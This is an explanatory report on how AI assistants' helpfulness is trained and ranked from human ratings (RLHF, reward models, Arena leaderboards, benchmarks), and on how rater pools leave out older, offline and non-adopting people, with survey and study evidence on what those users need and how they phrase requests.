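# Evaluating AI helpfulness for users absent from rater pools and benchmark populations

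## How is an AI system's helpfulness learned and scored from people's ratings?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer requests written in ordinary language. Each is built on a large language model, a system that has learned from a vast body of text to predict what comes next. To make the model a good assistant, developers train it further on people's judgements. A person reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one, and training on many thousands of these choices makes the model more likely to give answers that people like. People outside the companies that build them rank finished assistants in much the same way. The quality these choices are supposed to measure is usually called "helpfulness".

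Ratings come from paid raters, volunteers and existing users of chat software, who are mostly online and comfortable typing to a machine. Many of the people assistants are meant to serve are neither. To judge whether a helpfulness score based on these ratings holds for someone who has never rated anything and barely uses a computer, we need to know how the scores are produced.

### From one choice to a trained model

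Suppose a developer is training an assistant to handle everyday errands, and one practice request is "How do I renew my bus pass?" The assistant writes two answers. Answer A is a neat numbered list with steps to log in to the bus company's portal, upload a photo of your ID, pay, and download the confirmation. Answer B, in two sentences, tells the person to take the old pass and some ID to the ticket office. Both are accurate. A rater who is paid to compare answers on a laptop all afternoon picks A.

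The developer stores the request, the two answers and the choice, and a collection of these records is called preference data. Developers ask for choices because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, as Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Some raters also mark how strongly they prefer an answer, on a scale of five or eight steps, though developers commonly reduce this to "A" or "B" before training. Professional workforces produce most of the data for the popular models, but ordinary users contribute too. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reproduce a ChatGPT screen that asks the user to choose between two responses, and presume that the choices go into training. Lambert is more cautious, since a company may use these choices only to compare its models.

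Nobody can pay people to read every answer an assistant writes during training, so the developer builds a substitute for the rater. This is the reward model: a language model with an altered final layer, so that it takes in a request and an answer and puts out a single number. The developer adjusts it until the answers that raters chose get higher numbers than the answers they rejected. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, for experiments with paired comparisons, links the numbers to the choices:

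P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here P(A preferred to B) is the probability that a rater picks answer A over answer B, rA and rB are the scores of the two answers, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. If the reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4, the difference is 0.8, exp(−0.8) is about 0.45, and 1 divided by 1.45 is about 0.69. The model therefore predicts that about 69 raters in 100 would pick A. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same prediction, because only the difference counts. A higher score means only that raters would probably prefer that answer to the other one, which doesn't show that the answer is good in itself.

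Training adjusts the model's scores to make its average penalty small. The penalty for each record is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. If the model gives A a probability of 0.69, the penalty is −ln(0.69), or 0.37, when the rater picks A, and −ln(0.31), or 1.17, when the rater picks B. If 100 raters compare these two answers and 69 choose A, the best-fitting gap between the scores is ln(69/31), which is again 0.8. The 31 raters who preferred the ticket-office answer affect the model only by making this gap somewhat narrower.

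The last step is reinforcement learning. The assistant writes several answers to each of a large set of requests, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes the assistant more likely to write the kind of answer that scored well. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. OpenAI's InstructGPT established this approach in 2022, using about 33,000 requests for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. According to Lambert, the leading models of 2026 go through many rounds, and developers mix in other methods, especially reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the result. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the assistant directly on the preference pairs. In every version, training on preferences largely changes the assistant's style, meaning its tone, layout and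 how much an answer explains. Because the reward only approximates what people want, training too hard on it makes the assistant worse, so developers limit how far training moves the model from its starting point.

### The rater and the person who asks

Rosa is an invented but ordinary retired cleaner who has never used a chat assistant. She tries the finished assistant on her grandchild's old phone, asks about her bus pass, and gets something like answer A. She has no account on the portal and does not know what "upload" means. She doesn't think to write back and say so, and she puts the phone away.

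The afternoon rater belongs to the rater pool, the people whose judgements developers and evaluators use to train or rank a system. Rosa belongs to the target population, the people for whom a helpfulness score is meant to hold, at least if the developer says the assistant is for everybody. She is also in the coverage gap, the part of the target population that had no chance of entering the rater pool, because no draw from a list of online workers could include her. A schoolteacher who could have signed up as a rater but never did is only unsampled, and a good random draw would include such people.

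In this case, she lacks the rater's digital habits, which experienced users take for granted, such as typing a full request, following up, reading menus and knowing terms like "upload". Answer A depends on nearly all of these habits, but the rater has had them for twenty years and had no reason to notice.

### Leaderboards and benchmarks

The Bradley–Terry formula also ranks finished systems. The best-known such ranking is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, which began as a research project at UC Berkeley in 2023. A visitor to the website writes their own request and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor may continue the conversation, then votes for one of the answers, calls it a draw, or rejects both (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). The models' names appear only after the vote. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*,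 reported more than 10 million such evaluations by June 2026, and annualised revenue of 100 million dollars from selling analyses of them to AI companies and other businesses. The preferences of Arena's voters therefore matter a good deal to the people who build assistants.

To turn votes into a leaderboard, the evaluator applies the formula to models instead of answers, gives each model one score across all requests, and rescales the scores to resemble chess ratings. On the scale that *RSI Arena* (2026) borrows from Arena, a model with a 100-point lead over another is expected to win 64% of votes between the two. Multiplying the lead by 0.00576 converts it back to the formula's units. For the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese report on the rankings, lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1527 points, Gemini 4 Argon second with 1520, and Moonshot's Kimi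 K3 twenty-second with 1488. The seven-point lead of first place over second corresponds to an expected win rate, or share of comparisons won, of about 51%. The first-place model's expected win rate against the twenty-second is only about 56%.

Giving each model a single score is a strong simplification. Under the formula, model A's record against B and B's record against C determine how A should do against C. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested this on 1.8 million Arena votes and found that it fails for closely related models. The larger version of Meta's Llama 3 won 64.7% of its decided votes against the smaller one, whereas their results against other models implied 60.3%. Differences in taste between voters are one possible cause, but Arena's data cannot separate it from the others. Correcting for the mismatch hardly changed the order of the models.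 Bakshi and colleagues also point out that most reward models use the same formula, but reward models score single answers, and the test does not show that the formula fails there.

Arena adjusts its scores in several ways, but none of them deals with who votes. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* requires a model to have at least 1,000 votes before it appears, and reweights the votes because some pairs of models meet more often than others. Since May 2025 the default ranking has also adjusted for length and formatting, because voters tend to favour long answers with plenty of headings and lists. The dataset of votes does not identify the voters, as *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes, and one person may have cast many of them. Arena's *FAQ* describes a "diverse global community" that is open to everyone, and says that more voting makes the leaderboard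 more "reliable and representative". More votes do reduce random error, but another million from the same sort of visitor would not make the scores more representative of users like Rosa, who are missing from the pool of voters.

Unlike human ratings, a benchmark such as GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, scores a model by counting its correct answers to a fixed set of questions. Every model faces the same questions, and the marking doesn't depend on anyone's taste. But the benchmark's designers still use their judgement to choose the questions and decide which answers are correct, and a perfect score on school arithmetic doesn't show how well a model handles a question about a bus pass. Benchmarks also become less useful over time, because test questions leak into training data and evaluators can learn little from the remaining differences once the best models approach 100%.

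### Where AI replaces the rater

Language models now do much of the judging described so far. A model that scores answers in place of a person is called an LLM judge, and the main reason to use one is cost. Lambert puts the cost of a single human preference in 2026 at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and that of an AI judgement at less than a cent. Anthropic's Constitutional AI was the earliest documented large-scale use. A model receives a request, two answers and a principle from a written list, and selects the answer that better fits the principle. Its selections then serve as preference data, and training goes on as before.

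A newer method gives the judge a rubric, a list of criteria for a particular request. In an example that Lambert reprints, a museum curator asks for five obscure artifacts for an exhibition. The rubric has ten items, from hard rules (exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period) to looser principles such as engaging language. The judge scores an answer against these items, and the scores become the reward. This lets developers use reinforcement learning on requests that have no single right answer.

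Automated scoring still depends on human choices. People write the principles and instructions from which models generate rubrics, and the judge is usually a language model that itself went through preference training, so it reflects earlier raters' preferences. People also still establish the correct answers for benchmarks. Leading companies continue to buy human preference data and regard it as a competitive advantage. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little bias, while AI feedback has little noise but a lot of bias. That seems right about noise, but human data can have little bias only with respect to the people who did the rating.

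### Three meanings of "helpful"

An answer can be helpful in three senses: a rater preferred it, it is correct by a rubric or answer key, or it was useful to the person who asked. Writers on AI easily switch between these senses, but an answer can be helpful in one and not in another. Lambert stresses that a preferred answer may be incorrect, because it only had to be better than the alternative on the screen, and both may have been wrong. A correct answer may also fail to help the person who asked. Answer A would pass a rubric that asked for every step of the online renewal in the right order, but it left Rosa without a bus pass, though it would have been ideal for a commuter with a laptop.

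The guidance for raters aims at usefulness. In Lodoen and Orchard's summary, a helpful model completes tasks and answers questions, asks follow-up questions when necessary, and redirects ill-informed requests. By that standard, the best reply to the bus-pass request may have been a third one that asked whether the person wanted to renew by phone or in person, but the rater could only choose between the two replies shown. A rater who judges a stranger's request also has to guess what the stranger needs. Arena has less of this problem because its voters write their own requests, but they can vote before they have tried to act on the answer.

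Using ratings to score helpfulness assumes that the answers people prefer are the ones that are useful to them. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces this assumption through centuries of work on utility and choice. The premises it lists include that all preferences can be quantified and measured, and that a higher reward corresponds to better behaviour. The assumption may do little harm when the rater resembles the person asking. Where it fails, there is a gap between how much people like an answer and how much it benefits them. Measuring that gap requires following up with users, for example by checking a month later whether Rosa is riding the bus, because votes record only which answer people preferred.

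## Who rates AI answers, and who is missing?

The best-documented raters of AI answers were young, well educated and comfortable using the internet. Developers and researchers have since recruited larger and more varied groups, but they still find nearly all of them online, mostly among people who already use AI. About half of American adults do not use AI chatbots, and about a quarter of the world's population is offline.

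### The people behind the best-known datasets

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, which supplies data workers. In a screening test, candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked answers and wrote replies to delicate requests. OpenAI looked for people who agreed with its own researchers at least about 75% of the time. This is a reasonable way to find careful workers, but it meant OpenAI chose its raters partly because they shared the judgments of the people building the model.

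Nineteen of the contractors later filled in an anonymous survey. Fourteen were under 35, one was between 55 and 64, and nobody was older. Seventeen had a university degree, and the other two had finished high school. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, with American third, so most respondents were not American. But Rosa, the retired cleaner, would probably have been the oldest and least educated person in the pool.

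OpenAI told raters to decide borderline cases by asking which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant, so the raters' own lives mattered. That works well if the rater and the user live in similar ways, but a 28-year-old freelancer who applies the rule to Rosa's question will think of their own phone and online accounts. The requests were narrow too. Most came from customers of OpenAI's developer tools, who had joined from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees, and over 96% of the dataset was in English.

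Other developers recruited raters differently. Anthropic built its early helpfulness data, also in 2022, with crowd workers in the United States. OpenAssistant, a public project from 2023, let anyone on the internet write and rate answers. PRISM, a 2024 research dataset, paid people around the world to talk to AI models, rate the answers and describe themselves. Meta's Community Alignment dataset, from 2025, has nearly 200,000 comparisons from five countries.

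| Pool | Raters and countries | Recruitment | Age, education and other details |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 | About 40 contractors; among those surveyed, 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi, 17% American | Upwork and Scale AI, then a screening test | Of 19 surveyed, 74% under 35 and none 65 or over; 89% had a degree |
| Anthropic's helpfulness data, 2022 | Crowd workers in the United States | Amazon Mechanical Turk and Upwork | 68% white |
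| OpenAssistant, 2023 | More than 13,500 volunteers, writing in 35 languages | Open call on the internet | Of 226 surveyed, median age 26; 89% male |
| PRISM, 2024 | 1,500 people born in 75 countries | Prolific, a website for paid studies | US and UK groups matched to the census |
| Community Alignment, 2025 | More than 3,000 people in the US, India, Brazil, France and Italy | Separate recruitment in each country | Raters could write in their own language |
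| Arena, since 2023 | Unknown number of visitors from anywhere | Anyone can vote on the website | The public votes do not identify the voters |

Rater pools from before 2025 show where preference training started, and researchers still reuse some of their data, but these pools do not describe the people who rate answers for the assistants of late 2026.

PRISM and Community Alignment show that a developer can ask raters who they are and recruit well beyond the United States. But every pool in the table requires raters to have an internet connection, a device, and enough confidence to sign up on a website and type to a machine. Recruiting in India or Brazil still reaches only the people there who can do such work online.

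Laboratories disclose much less about their current commercial rater pools than OpenAI did in 2022. In the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic wrote that it engages workers through data platforms to choose between answers and test its models, and described its standards for their pay and conditions. It did not give their number, ages, schooling or countries. Lambert reports that companies treat preference data as a competitive advantage, which is likely one reason they publish so little about the people who produce it.

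### What Arena's chats reveal about its visitors

There is no record of who votes on Arena, so researchers have to rely on indirect clues, such as language. *Whose Facts Count?* (Zahra, Sk. and Chung, 2026) sampled 600 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chats from 2023 on the website that hosted Arena. Of these 600, 458 (76.3%) were in English, 11 were in Chinese, and Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian had one each.

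For comparison, Zahra and colleagues use an estimate that English accounts for 25.9% of the world's internet users. They credit it to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, but their reference list has no ITU source. It does list the website Internet World Stats, whose 2020 estimates have the same figure for English and also match the comparison's figures for Chinese, Spanish, Arabic and Indonesian. Internet World Stats counted each person under only one language, so an engineer in Delhi who speaks Hindi at home and types to chatbots in English may count only as a Hindi speaker.

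So the baseline is old and only a rough guide to how many people would choose to type in English. Zahra and colleagues concede that such estimates are disputed but doubt that another source would reverse the pattern. They are probably right, because the gap is 50 percentage points and chance could shift the 76.3% figure by only three or four points.

It would be wrong, though, to read the 76.3% as a fact about Arena's voters today.

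The chats date from 2023, when most models were much weaker in languages other than English, and they record conversations rather than votes. They don't show the users' age or schooling, or which users went on to vote. Zahra and colleagues conclude that Arena ranks what English-speaking early adopters prefer. That is plausible for 2023, but their sample supports only the part about English.

The other half of their audit shows how much one contributor can skew a benchmark. SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in October 2024, has 4,326 short factual questions, each with one accepted answer. Zahra and colleagues traced 117 of them, all about when Colombian municipalities were founded, to one contributor. A model that answered all 117 correctly would score 2.7 percentage points higher than an otherwise equal model that answered none of them correctly.

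The 128 questions about Colombia also make SimpleQA look more international than it is. In total, 362 questions, or 8.4% of the benchmark, refer to the Global South (roughly, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America). The 234 that are not about Colombia make up 5.4%. Only 159 of the 15,401 links supporting the answers lead to Wikipedia in a language other than English, and 72 of those are Spanish entries on Colombian municipalities.

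Zahra and colleagues also scored every question for cultural narrowness, but these scores deserve less trust than the counts. On two of the six criteria, their two human coders agreed less often than chance would predict. The count of 117 questions about founding dates does not depend on the scores.

### Rating sites attract people who already use AI

Many academic studies, including PRISM, recruit their raters through Prolific. In September 2025, Zhou, Gligorić and colleagues asked 500 American participants on the site how often they used AI chatbots, using Prolific's standard sampling without extra filters (*Attention to Non-Adopters*, 2025). Fewer than 5% had never used one.

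Zhou and colleagues contrast this with the 66% of US adults who had never used ChatGPT, according to a survey Pew Research Center published in June 2025. But the Prolific survey covered AI chatbots in general, while Pew's figure covers only ChatGPT. Someone who used only Google's Gemini would be a user in the first survey and a non-user in the second.

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) allows a fairer comparison because it covers chatbots in general as well as ChatGPT. It reports that 49% of US adults use at least one chatbot. The other 51% use none, compared with "fewer than 5%" of Prolific's participants, so non-users are at least ten times as common among US adults as on Prolific. The gap in September 2025 was probably a little larger, since chatbot use was still growing. ChatGPT use rose from 34% of US adults in 2025 to 44% in the 2026 report, although part of the rise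 may come from a change in the wording of the question.

Matching a sample to the census doesn't close this gap, because the sample can have the right number of 70-year-olds and still include only those who do paid online surveys. For a separate survey about everyday tasks, Zhou and colleagues needed non-adopters, whom they defined as people who rarely or never use chat assistants. They used Prolific's option for matching the US population by age, sex and ethnicity, and randomly turned away people who used AI often. Of the 136 non-adopters they recruited, 98 used chatbots every few months and only 38 had never used one.

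The Prolific check covers one site in one country, and the workforces that AI companies hire could look different. But they are unlikely to include many more beginners, because anyone who compares chatbot answers for a living gains plenty of experience with chatbots in the first week. So a developer who wants the judgement of people new to AI has to keep recruiting new raters.

### The half of American adults who do not use chatbots

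For the Pew report, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026. Pew recruits its panel mostly by writing to randomly chosen home addresses, and it interviewed 189 of the respondents by telephone, so the survey can reach some people whom a website cannot. Pew also weights the answers so that the sample matches the population on characteristics including how often people use the internet.

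Chatbot use varies most by age. Of adults aged 65 and over, 77% do not use chatbots, compared with 58% of those aged 50 to 64 and 34% of those under 30. By income, 59% of lower-income adults are non-users, compared with 34% of upper-income adults. Men and women differ by only three percentage points. Adults aged 65 and over, the group with the highest share of non-users, were also absent from the InstructGPT raters who answered OpenAI's survey.

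Why don't they use chatbots? Pew Research Center offered non-users five possible reasons and let them pick as many as applied:

| Reason | Major reason | Major or minor reason |
|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 60% | 83% |
| Worried about personal information | 54% | 79% |
| Don't trust the accuracy | 45% | 76% |
| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 55% |
| Others would judge them | 3% | 14% |

Two-thirds of non-users also think they are unlikely to start within a year. If most of these people do not want an AI assistant, a developer could reasonably respond to the concern about missing raters by saying that helpfulness scores need only hold for people who do.

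About 21% of non-users, or roughly one American adult in nine, say they are at least somewhat likely to start using a chatbot within a year. Current ratings contain very little from people like these likely next users. Other non-users' lack of interest may partly reflect the product. Someone who expects a chatbot to be confusing or useless will probably tick "not interested", and Pew's figures don't distinguish this person from someone who would refuse even an excellent assistant.

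People also receive AI answers without opening a chatbot. Gottfried and colleagues found that 60% of US adults read the AI summaries that appear above search results. Since only 49% use chatbots, at least 11% of adults must read AI summaries without using a chatbot. They did not choose to use AI, but someone still has to decide which summaries are helpful to them.

### The two billion people who are offline

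Most Americans who do not use AI have an internet connection. Worldwide, many people do not. ITU (2026) estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, use the internet in 2026, and that 2 billion do not.

Where people live matters most to whether they are online. In high-income countries 93% of people are online, compared with 32% in low-income countries. The figure is 82% in cities and 63% in the countryside. The gaps are smaller between men (79%) and women (74%), and between people aged 15 to 24 (86%) and everyone else (74%).

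Most people who are offline live within range of a mobile network. ITU estimates that 97% of the world's population is covered by at least a 3G network. Since 76% are online, at least 21% are covered but offline, out of 24% offline in total. Some have no phone. In low-income countries, only 57% of people aged ten and over own a mobile phone. Others cannot afford the data. In the least developed countries, a basic mobile data plan costs 6.1% of average national income per person, about three times the 2% that international agencies treat as affordable. ITU also stresses digital skills, without which an affordable connection may be of little use.

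It is unclear how far the American evidence applies to people who have never been online, because everyone Zhou and colleagues interviewed or surveyed had internet access and could use a computer or phone. A survey on Prolific can't show how much a retired teacher in Ohio who has never tried ChatGPT has in common with a farmer in Malawi who has never been online.

### Where people drop out

People can be missing from the rater pool because they are offline, are online but don't use AI, or use AI but never rate its answers. The figures above allow a rough count.

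If the United States is close to the average for high-income countries, about seven in 100 American adults are offline. Another 44 or so are online but do not use chatbots, and 49 use them. About half of those 49 use a chatbot every day, so they have far more chances to rate answers than occasional users do. Worldwide, 24 people in 100 are offline, but the Pew figures can't be used to divide the other 76 into users and non-users of AI.

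The number of AI users who also rate answers is the hardest to count, because companies do not publish how many of their users' choices end up in training. Even if each of Arena's roughly 10 million evaluations came from a different person, its voters would be only about one in 630 internet users. InstructGPT, OpenAssistant, PRISM and Community Alignment together had roughly 18,000 raters, or about three for every million internet users.

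A small sample can represent a large population. Pew can describe the adult population of the United States with 5,119 people because it draws them at random from nearly all home addresses and then corrects for the groups that answer less often. Arena's voters and a company's contractors are not randomly sampled like this.

Some stages also exclude people more completely than others. People who are offline are in the coverage gap and cannot sign up to Prolific, while people who are online but do not use AI can, and a few do. Rosa is in the gap too, even though a statistician might count her as an internet user because she has been online on her grandchild's phone.

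An evaluator can give extra weight to people who are rare in a sample, but not to people who are absent from it. Even those who are present may be too few to represent their group. Fewer than 25 of the 500 Americans in the Prolific check had never used a chatbot, and they would have to represent half of the country's adults.

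## What do the missing people want help with, and how do they ask?

People who rarely or never use chat assistants have somewhat different priorities from current users, and some of them describe their problems in ways that an assistant or rater can easily misunderstand. A developer who collects test requests only from current users will miss this shift in requests between the two groups, however carefully raters judge the answers.

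The evidence comes mainly from American non-adopters, older people with phones, and young adults new to ChatGPT, nearly all of whom were already online.

### What non-adopters find hard

In spring 2024, Zhou and colleagues interviewed 23 people from nine US states about their daily lives. Fourteen had never used a chat assistant, and eight of the other nine had used one ten times or fewer. The researchers began with people in their own communities and found others by referral. Nineteen were women, partly because the team contacted more women and partly because more of the men had used chat assistants too often to qualify.

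Asking such people what they would use AI for doesn't work well. In 15 pilot sessions, newcomers struggled to imagine any uses, and the researchers worried that typical demonstrations (writing code, answering trivia) would teach them that those were the correct ones. So the interviewers asked what was tedious, difficult or badly explained in people's lives, and showed recordings of ChatGPT only afterwards. They then sorted the answers into needs:

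| Need | Interviewees, out of 23 |
|---|---|
| Unpaid organising, coordinating and planning | 10 |
| Domestic work, including keeping track of it | 9 |
| Constantly learning new technology | 9 |
| Using existing software | 7 |
| Supporting other people emotionally | 7 |
| Communicating across cultures and generations | 7 |
| Making sense of information that a search can't settle | 5 |
| Finding physical accommodations | 5 |
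| Routine physical chores | 5 |

One interviewee quit a nursing degree after five years because they were uncomfortable with the computer. Another had spent almost two years looking for a dentist and blamed the clinics' online booking. A third wanted to consult someone who understood pensions. By contrast, 16 of the 23 interviewees had no trouble with tasks such as calculations and creative work. A school arithmetic benchmark like GSM8K therefore tests assistants on something most of these people could already do.

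### What they consider important

In their Prolific survey a year later, Zhou and colleagues compared the 136 non-adopters with 94 frequent users. Each person picked the three of ten kinds of task that were most important in their work or personal life. Non-adopters were over four times as likely to pick physical tasks, such as cleaning, cooking and yard work, and 60% more likely to pick caring for others. Frequent users more often picked creative tasks, reading and writing, and "technology navigation", such as uploading tax documents.

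The gap for physical tasks is far too large to be due to chance, but the gap for caregiving might be. If the two groups had identical priorities, comparing them on ten unrelated tasks would still produce at least one gap as large as the caregiving one about one time in six.

Frequent users also gave technology navigation more weight, which is odd because the interviews had found so many non-adopters struggling with software. But someone who avoids online forms may not consider them important, even if they find them difficult. Zhou and colleagues also asked for the three most painful tasks, and on many of these the groups did not differ significantly. If anything, frequent users found learning new skills more painful. So the survey is good evidence that the two groups value different things, but weak evidence that they struggle with different things. People who value yard work also don't necessarily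 want a chatbot's help with it. The interviews suggest that requests for help with the planning around such work are more promising, such as getting a teacher and a decorator to agree on a date and a budget.

Non-adopters in the survey also had less education and lived in less urban places. People without a two-year degree were nearly three times less likely to be frequent users than people with professional degrees or doctorates. Rural participants were 40% less likely than urban ones, and women 30% less likely than men. The exact ratios are somewhat uncertain because they depend on how many frequent users the researchers turned away. The gender gap is larger than the three points Pew found in 2026, but Pew counted anyone who uses chatbots at all, so the explanation may be that women use them less often.

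Everyone in both studies lived in the United States, and the interviews were in English over video calls. Only 18 of the 230 survey participants were 65 or older. Taking part required basic digital skills, so Rosa would probably have been missing here too.

### Do they want an assistant at all?

Many interviewees wanted to learn to use chat assistants but expected it to be hard. One said they were bad with technology and that "no one wanted to help me". Another had a younger sister who kept promising a lesson but never gave one. Zhou and colleagues conclude that many non-adopters face obstacles and are not determined to avoid AI. That seems right for these 23 people, but anyone who agrees to discuss chat assistants for up to an hour is probably more curious than the average non-user.

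*Exploring Information Access in Aging Populations and Those With Dementia* (Rogers, McGeown and Moshfeghi, 2026) found similar openness in the United Kingdom. It surveyed 286 older adults with an average age of 73, about a third of whom had dementia or mild cognitive impairment. Only 14% used generative AI, but 69% of the non-users would consider it. Pew's American survey found nearly the reverse, with two-thirds of non-users unlikely to start within a year. The questions differ, since people can say they would "consider" something without expecting to do it within a year. The British participants were also volunteers who filled in an online survey, and 98% of them used web search.

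Most non-users had never considered using generative AI. Of the non-users, 46% had heard of it but never considered using it, and 35% had never heard of it. Only eight people had tried it and stopped or disliked it. Some asked for free training at a library, or for someone with the time to explain it. Others wrote that "nothing" would persuade them.

*Learning from Elders* (Li, Chung and colleagues, 2025) describes a large retirement community in Seattle where 85% of residents wanted to learn more about the technologies on offer, but at most 12% actively used them. So many non-users would probably try an assistant if somebody sat down with them, but nobody knows how many would keep using it.

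### A benchmark for unfamiliar situations

Zhou and colleagues argue that developers should build tests around these needs. Research on technology help has mostly studied help for technical people, such as writing code, and tests of AI agents that use websites have focused on shopping, restaurants and travel. Tests of filing taxes with free software or booking a medical appointment would suit non-adopters better. A developer could extend a tool that helps doctors get an insurer's approval for a procedure so that it also helps patients understand their coverage.

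Their most detailed proposal is a task called "sensemaking", in which someone suddenly becomes ill or loses mobility and has to understand medical information, arrange practical matters and change daily routines at short notice. The assistant receives a profile of the person and a request, for instance from someone who has surgery in a week and wants to avoid discomfort and injury until then. It should outline a plan, find relevant information and teach the person gradually over several messages. Evaluators would check the facts and ask whether the person felt in control, understood the topic better and learned strategies for similar problems.

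This comes closer to measuring usefulness than a vote between two answers does. But it would be expensive, because a real person has to go through the whole conversation, and the proposal does not include a scoring method for comparing models. The sample request also describes a non-adopter's problem the way an experienced user would, in fluent and complete prose with a deadline, a goal and a clear question at the end.

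### How older adults describe a technical problem

Sharifi, Shomee and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Older Adults in Digital Technology Use with Foundation Models*, collected requests in people's own words. They asked adults aged 60 and over to send the research team any question that came up about their phones or tablets, for up to eight weeks. Few questions arrived, because participants asked their families first. The researchers therefore also recruited family members and other helpers, who passed on the messages they had received. In the end they had 57 requests from 27 older adults, with a median age of 66. They identified four communication problems:

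| Problem | Times coded | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incompleteness: critical context is missing | 24 | A woman of 61 wrote that "it's blown up so huge I can't move it" |
| Under-specification: relevant details are missing | 13 | A woman of 62 couldn't understand what people were saying in a cooking video |
| Over-specification: the message has details nobody needs | 12 | A woman of 60 couldn't download a phone statement, and explained that her son was away and needed it for his employer |
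| Verbosity: so much detail that the main problem is hard to find | 9 | A man of 80 asked about combining two start screens, and brought in his favourites and a Facebook mix-up |

In the cooking video example, the missing detail matters a lot because the woman might have needed subtitles, a translation or more volume. Vocabulary also caused trouble. One person called voice commands "tongue", and another described a locked phone as "power going off".

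The median length of these messages was 65 words, so an evaluator who imitates inexperienced users by cutting requests to five words would miss many of them. Some of the "unnecessary" detail could also be useful. For example, a helper who knows that an employer will reimburse the phone bill can work out what kind of statement the son needs.

Sharifi and colleagues then tested whether a language model could turn these messages into better questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, read each message and asked up to three follow-up questions. It used the answers to rewrite the message as a clear question and propose a solution. Google searches using the original messages returned a correct solution in the top five results 35% of the time, compared with 69% for the rewritten questions. The accuracy of the AI's solutions also rose, from 46% to 69%.

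The rewritten questions also contained new information from the follow-up answers, so better wording does not necessarily explain all of this.

In a separate experiment, 48 younger adults, with a median age of 28, read the older adults' messages and GPT-4o's rewrites of them. They reported understanding 65.8% of the originals and 93.7% of the rewrites. The difference is probably somewhat inflated, because the experiment used only rewrites that experts had already marked as correct, and readers saw each original just before its rewrite, which helped them understand the rewrite.

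The 65.8% matters more for helpfulness scores. These readers were about as young as most of the InstructGPT raters who answered OpenAI's survey, they scored very high on digital literacy, and most had experience helping others with technology. They still said they understood only about two-thirds of the real requests. A rater who doesn't understand a request can't tell which answer solves the problem, and will probably choose the one that looks better.

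The older adults seemed likely to manage their side of the exchange. Another 34 people, with a median age of 72, read GPT-4o's follow-up questions and its correct solutions. They said they could answer 80% of the questions and maybe another 10%, and could follow 82% of the solutions and maybe another 13%. But they did not carry out the instructions. People with better device skills were more confident, and the sample had no digital beginners, so these figures are probably too optimistic for someone like Rosa.

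Follow-up questions can also be a burden. In the British survey, people with dementia or mild cognitive impairment reported more need to reword their web searches, and more trouble remembering what they were searching for, than other older adults did. They may be able to handle one follow-up question but not three in a row.

Sharifi and colleagues had GPT-4o write another 514 requests in the same style for training and testing. They first called this dataset OATS ("Older Adults request Tech Support") and later renamed it STAQ. Each request comes with a clearer version, and some of these show the danger of rewriting without asking. One invented user complains that Facebook isn't working like before and wants it back to normal. In the "clearer" version, the user asks how to restore the earlier version or settings, which is a guess, because the user may only have been logged out.

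### Simple words or missing facts?

If an assistant does badly on such messages, the cause could be the informal wording or the missing information. Jin, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of wording alone in *Prompt Privilege in Large Language Models*. They had GPT-5.5 rewrite multiple-choice medical questions in several styles, including one meant to resemble the writing of a person with limited health and digital literacy, and told it to keep every clinical fact and answer option. A smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, then answered 82.4% of the low-literacy versions correctly, compared with 83.4% of the original questions when they came with expert-style instructions to reason carefully.

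That one-point gap was the only statistically significant difference between any two styles, and the margin of error puts it between 0.1 and 1.9 points. So simple language alone does little harm to a recent model on this test. Together with the older adults' requests, this suggests that missing information is the bigger problem, though the comparison is loose because the two studies used different models and tasks. The test questions also include every relevant fact and a list of possible answers, which real beginners don't supply, and GPT-5.5's imitation of beginners may not sound much like them.

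### What people learn with practice

*Understanding Learner-LLM Chatbot Interactions and the Impact of Prompting Guidelines* (Koyuturk, Theophilou and colleagues, 2025) examines how beginners talk to a chatbot. The study used Prolific to recruit 107 adults in the UK and US, aged 18 to 32, who had used ChatGPT at most twice. Their task was to make ChatGPT act as a personal teacher who explains the dangers of social media. Each person tried three times, received one of three sets of prompting advice, and tried three more times, which gave 642 conversations between October 2023 and February 2024.

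A typical weak prompt briefly named a topic without saying what ChatGPT should do with it. After the training, some people stated more goals and more often described the role ChatGPT should play, while others, who had received different advice, more often told ChatGPT to ask them questions. Their prompts and the resulting conversations improved modestly, and no set of advice was clearly better than the others. Everyone received some training, so part of the improvement may have come from practice. GPT-4o did most of the scoring, with an average accuracy of 73% against human labels.

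*Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (2025) reports a similar finding for students doing data science homework. Technically experienced students gave AI clearer context and broke their tasks into parts, while novices tended to turn to it when they ran into difficulties. Demonstrations and extra time helped students write clearer prompts, but they still found it hard to judge the answers. These students and the young adults on Prolific were new to AI or to programming but already familiar with computers.

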